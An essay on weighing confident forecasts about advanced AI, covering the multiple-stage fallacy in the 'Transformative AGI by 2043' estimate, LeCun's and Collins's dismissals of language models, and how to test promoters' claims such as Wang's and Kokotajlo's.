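In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an online discussion of the paper, a critic addressed as Paul objects that most of these steps are not strictly necessary. He compares the method to adding five independent random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average, and asking whether the total will be above average. The right answer is 50%. Someone who requires all five numbers to be above average gets

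(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%

because that method ignores the cases in which a high number makes up for a low one. Very efficient algorithms could likewise make up for a shortage of chips, and a sufficiently clever AI could manage with clumsier robots.

A co-author replied that the estimates already account for dependence between the steps, since each is conditional on the ones before it. He would have given some of the later steps much lower probabilities on their own. Paul answered that this doesn't help, and he is right about the logic. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the chance that all ten steps happen. If AI could also reach the same outcome with only eight of them, the chance of that outcome is higher.

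With ten steps, ordinary caution about each one can also make the final probability very low. The geometric mean of the steps in the table is about 58%. Raising every step to 80% would increase the result from 0.4% to 11%, so a forecaster who never goes above 80% on any step cannot get a result above 11%, whatever the evidence. This problem is often called the multiple-stage fallacy, though the multiplication itself is sound.

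Paul and the author agreed that they disagreed mainly about how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI takes over much of the research, the later steps become easier together, and the estimates are much too low. If it doesn't, the estimates look more reasonable.

Nothing that happened by the end of 2026 settles whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast of "less than 1%" is right. They expected huge progress, and their forecast allows for AI that is superhuman but expensive, or cheap but uneven. Their definition also seems to require robots, so it is much more demanding than Altman's superhuman machine intelligence, which covers only intellectual work. One of them said he would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition. Anyone who quotes "less than 1%" as a general dismissal of powerful AI is misusing it.

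### Four tests

Before giving much weight to a dismissal, a reader should find out whether the speaker means that a law of nature forbids the technology, that no one yet knows how to build it, or that it won't arrive by a certain date. The reader should also check whether the argument covers everything the speaker rules out. Campbell's calculation covered only one badly flown rocket, but he ruled out others too.

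LeCun's dismissal of language models is a current case where this matters. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes how he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, believing that language models are a dead end. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi*, a Vietnamese article from December 2026, explains one of his reasons. A large model trains on roughly 100 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

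16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that more text will not be enough for human-level intelligence. The arithmetic is fine, but children who are born blind take in almost none of this and still grow up intelligent. The argument also covers only models that learn from text, and the leading companies now train theirs on images and video as well.

A confident dismissal is also easier to weigh when the speaker states a probability. "Impossible" might mean 10%, as "remote" did for Fermi, or one in a million, and a reader with a decision to make needs to know which. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do very well here, because they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, a forecast anyone can score that year.

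Speakers should also be able to name something that would change their minds and that would happen well before the technology arrives. Yudkowsky's question to the panel is a good way to test this, because people who are certain about the next thirty years should be able to name something that will not happen in the next two.

Finally, a reader can check whether technology has already passed a limit that the same speaker set earlier and, if it has, whether the speaker has changed the explanation or only moved the limit. One such failure doesn't prove the next claim wrong, but unlike other people's mistakes, it is direct evidence about this speaker's reasoning.

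### A dismissal from September 2026

*LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, by the British sociologist of science Harry Collins, is a good case to apply these tests to. It was published a few days after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries where people have already fixed the rules or cleaned the data, as in chess, mathematics and protein folding. But scientists often have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result. In the 1980s people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it worked from data that already fitted them. Collins argues that scientists make such decisions as members of a community that invents new language for new problems, and that a language model only imitates membership by analysing what such communities have written.

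This is a claim about a missing method. The editors write "never" in their introduction, but when Collins asks whether anyone can build a machine that mimics human intelligence, he answers "Not yet". Velpeau's compilers strengthened his claim in the same way. Nobody can score "Not yet" because it has no date or probability.

The argument works better against a model that learns a science only from its publications than against one that spends every day in a laboratory, picking up new terms as scientists coin them and suggesting some of its own. Collins believes people become members of a group through immersion in its language and activities, so he would need to explain why a machine could not do the same.

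He does better on what would change his mind. He sets consciousness aside and says a good enough mimic would satisfy him, so he can't later object that a successful machine doesn't really understand. One fair test would be whether specialists in some field adopt a new concept that an AI introduced. Another would be whether they can pick out the AI in a long conversation about unpublished work.

In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, however, Collins argued that no computer would become fluent in a natural language unless it was fully embedded in human society. He now calls language models' success at mimicking fluent language "stunning". He maintains that a very careful observer can still tell the difference, and he may be right, but much the same theory led him in 2018 to expect far less than what happened.

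So Collins gives a useful account of what current models may lack but only weak evidence about how long they will lack it. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that specialists will adopt a concept from an AI by 2036 should lower that to about 39% if his dismissal is as informative as those in the first example. To justify lowering it to 5%, experts like Collins would have to be 19 times as likely to dismiss a technology that fails as one that succeeds, and nothing in his record suggests that they are.

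### The same tests for promises

Enthusiasts can also make the same forecast regardless of the evidence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 technologies will succeed, and that promoters promise success for all 50 and for 90% of the 950 that will fail. Of the 905 technologies they promote, 50 succeed, or 5.5%. Their promise therefore raises the estimated chance of success by only half a percentage point from the 5% base rate.

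Arguments for promises can also have the reverse of the flaw in the ten steps, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. A promoter lists 20 routes to a technology, gives each a modest 5%, and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one works is then

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

But if all 20 routes depend on the same unsolved problem, the true figure could be close to 5%.

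After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, confidently promised that superintelligence was arriving and that AI would soon automate its own improvement (Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). He argues that the proof was harder than the work in nearly every other field, so raw intelligence no longer holds machines back. But a task that is hard for people may not be hard in the way that running a hospital is, as Hofstadter learned from chess. Wang gives neither a probability nor a date for his forecast.

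Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, was more specific. NDTV reports that in October 2026 he said superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, or between October 2027 and April 2028. But he said only that it "could" arrive then, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't, and people would still have to agree on what counts as superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has made equally bold forecasts in a form that others can check. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median dates and the month he gave each one. He moved his median from 2029 to 2027 in December 2022, and it was still 2027 in January 2025.

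| | Collins | Wang | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Language models can't do frontier science | Superintelligence is arriving | Even odds of AGI by about 2027, as of early 2024 |
| Basis | A missing method | One extraordinary result | The pace of progress |
| Date | None | "Soon" | 2027 |
| Probability | None | None | 50% |
| What would count against it | An AI that specialists accept as one of them | Unclear | No AGI by the end of 2027 |

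A 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens, so the end of 2027 will not settle whether Kokotajlo was right. But his full set of dates implies what he expected for the years before and after, and readers can compare those expectations with events as they happen, which they can't do with Wang's undated "soon."
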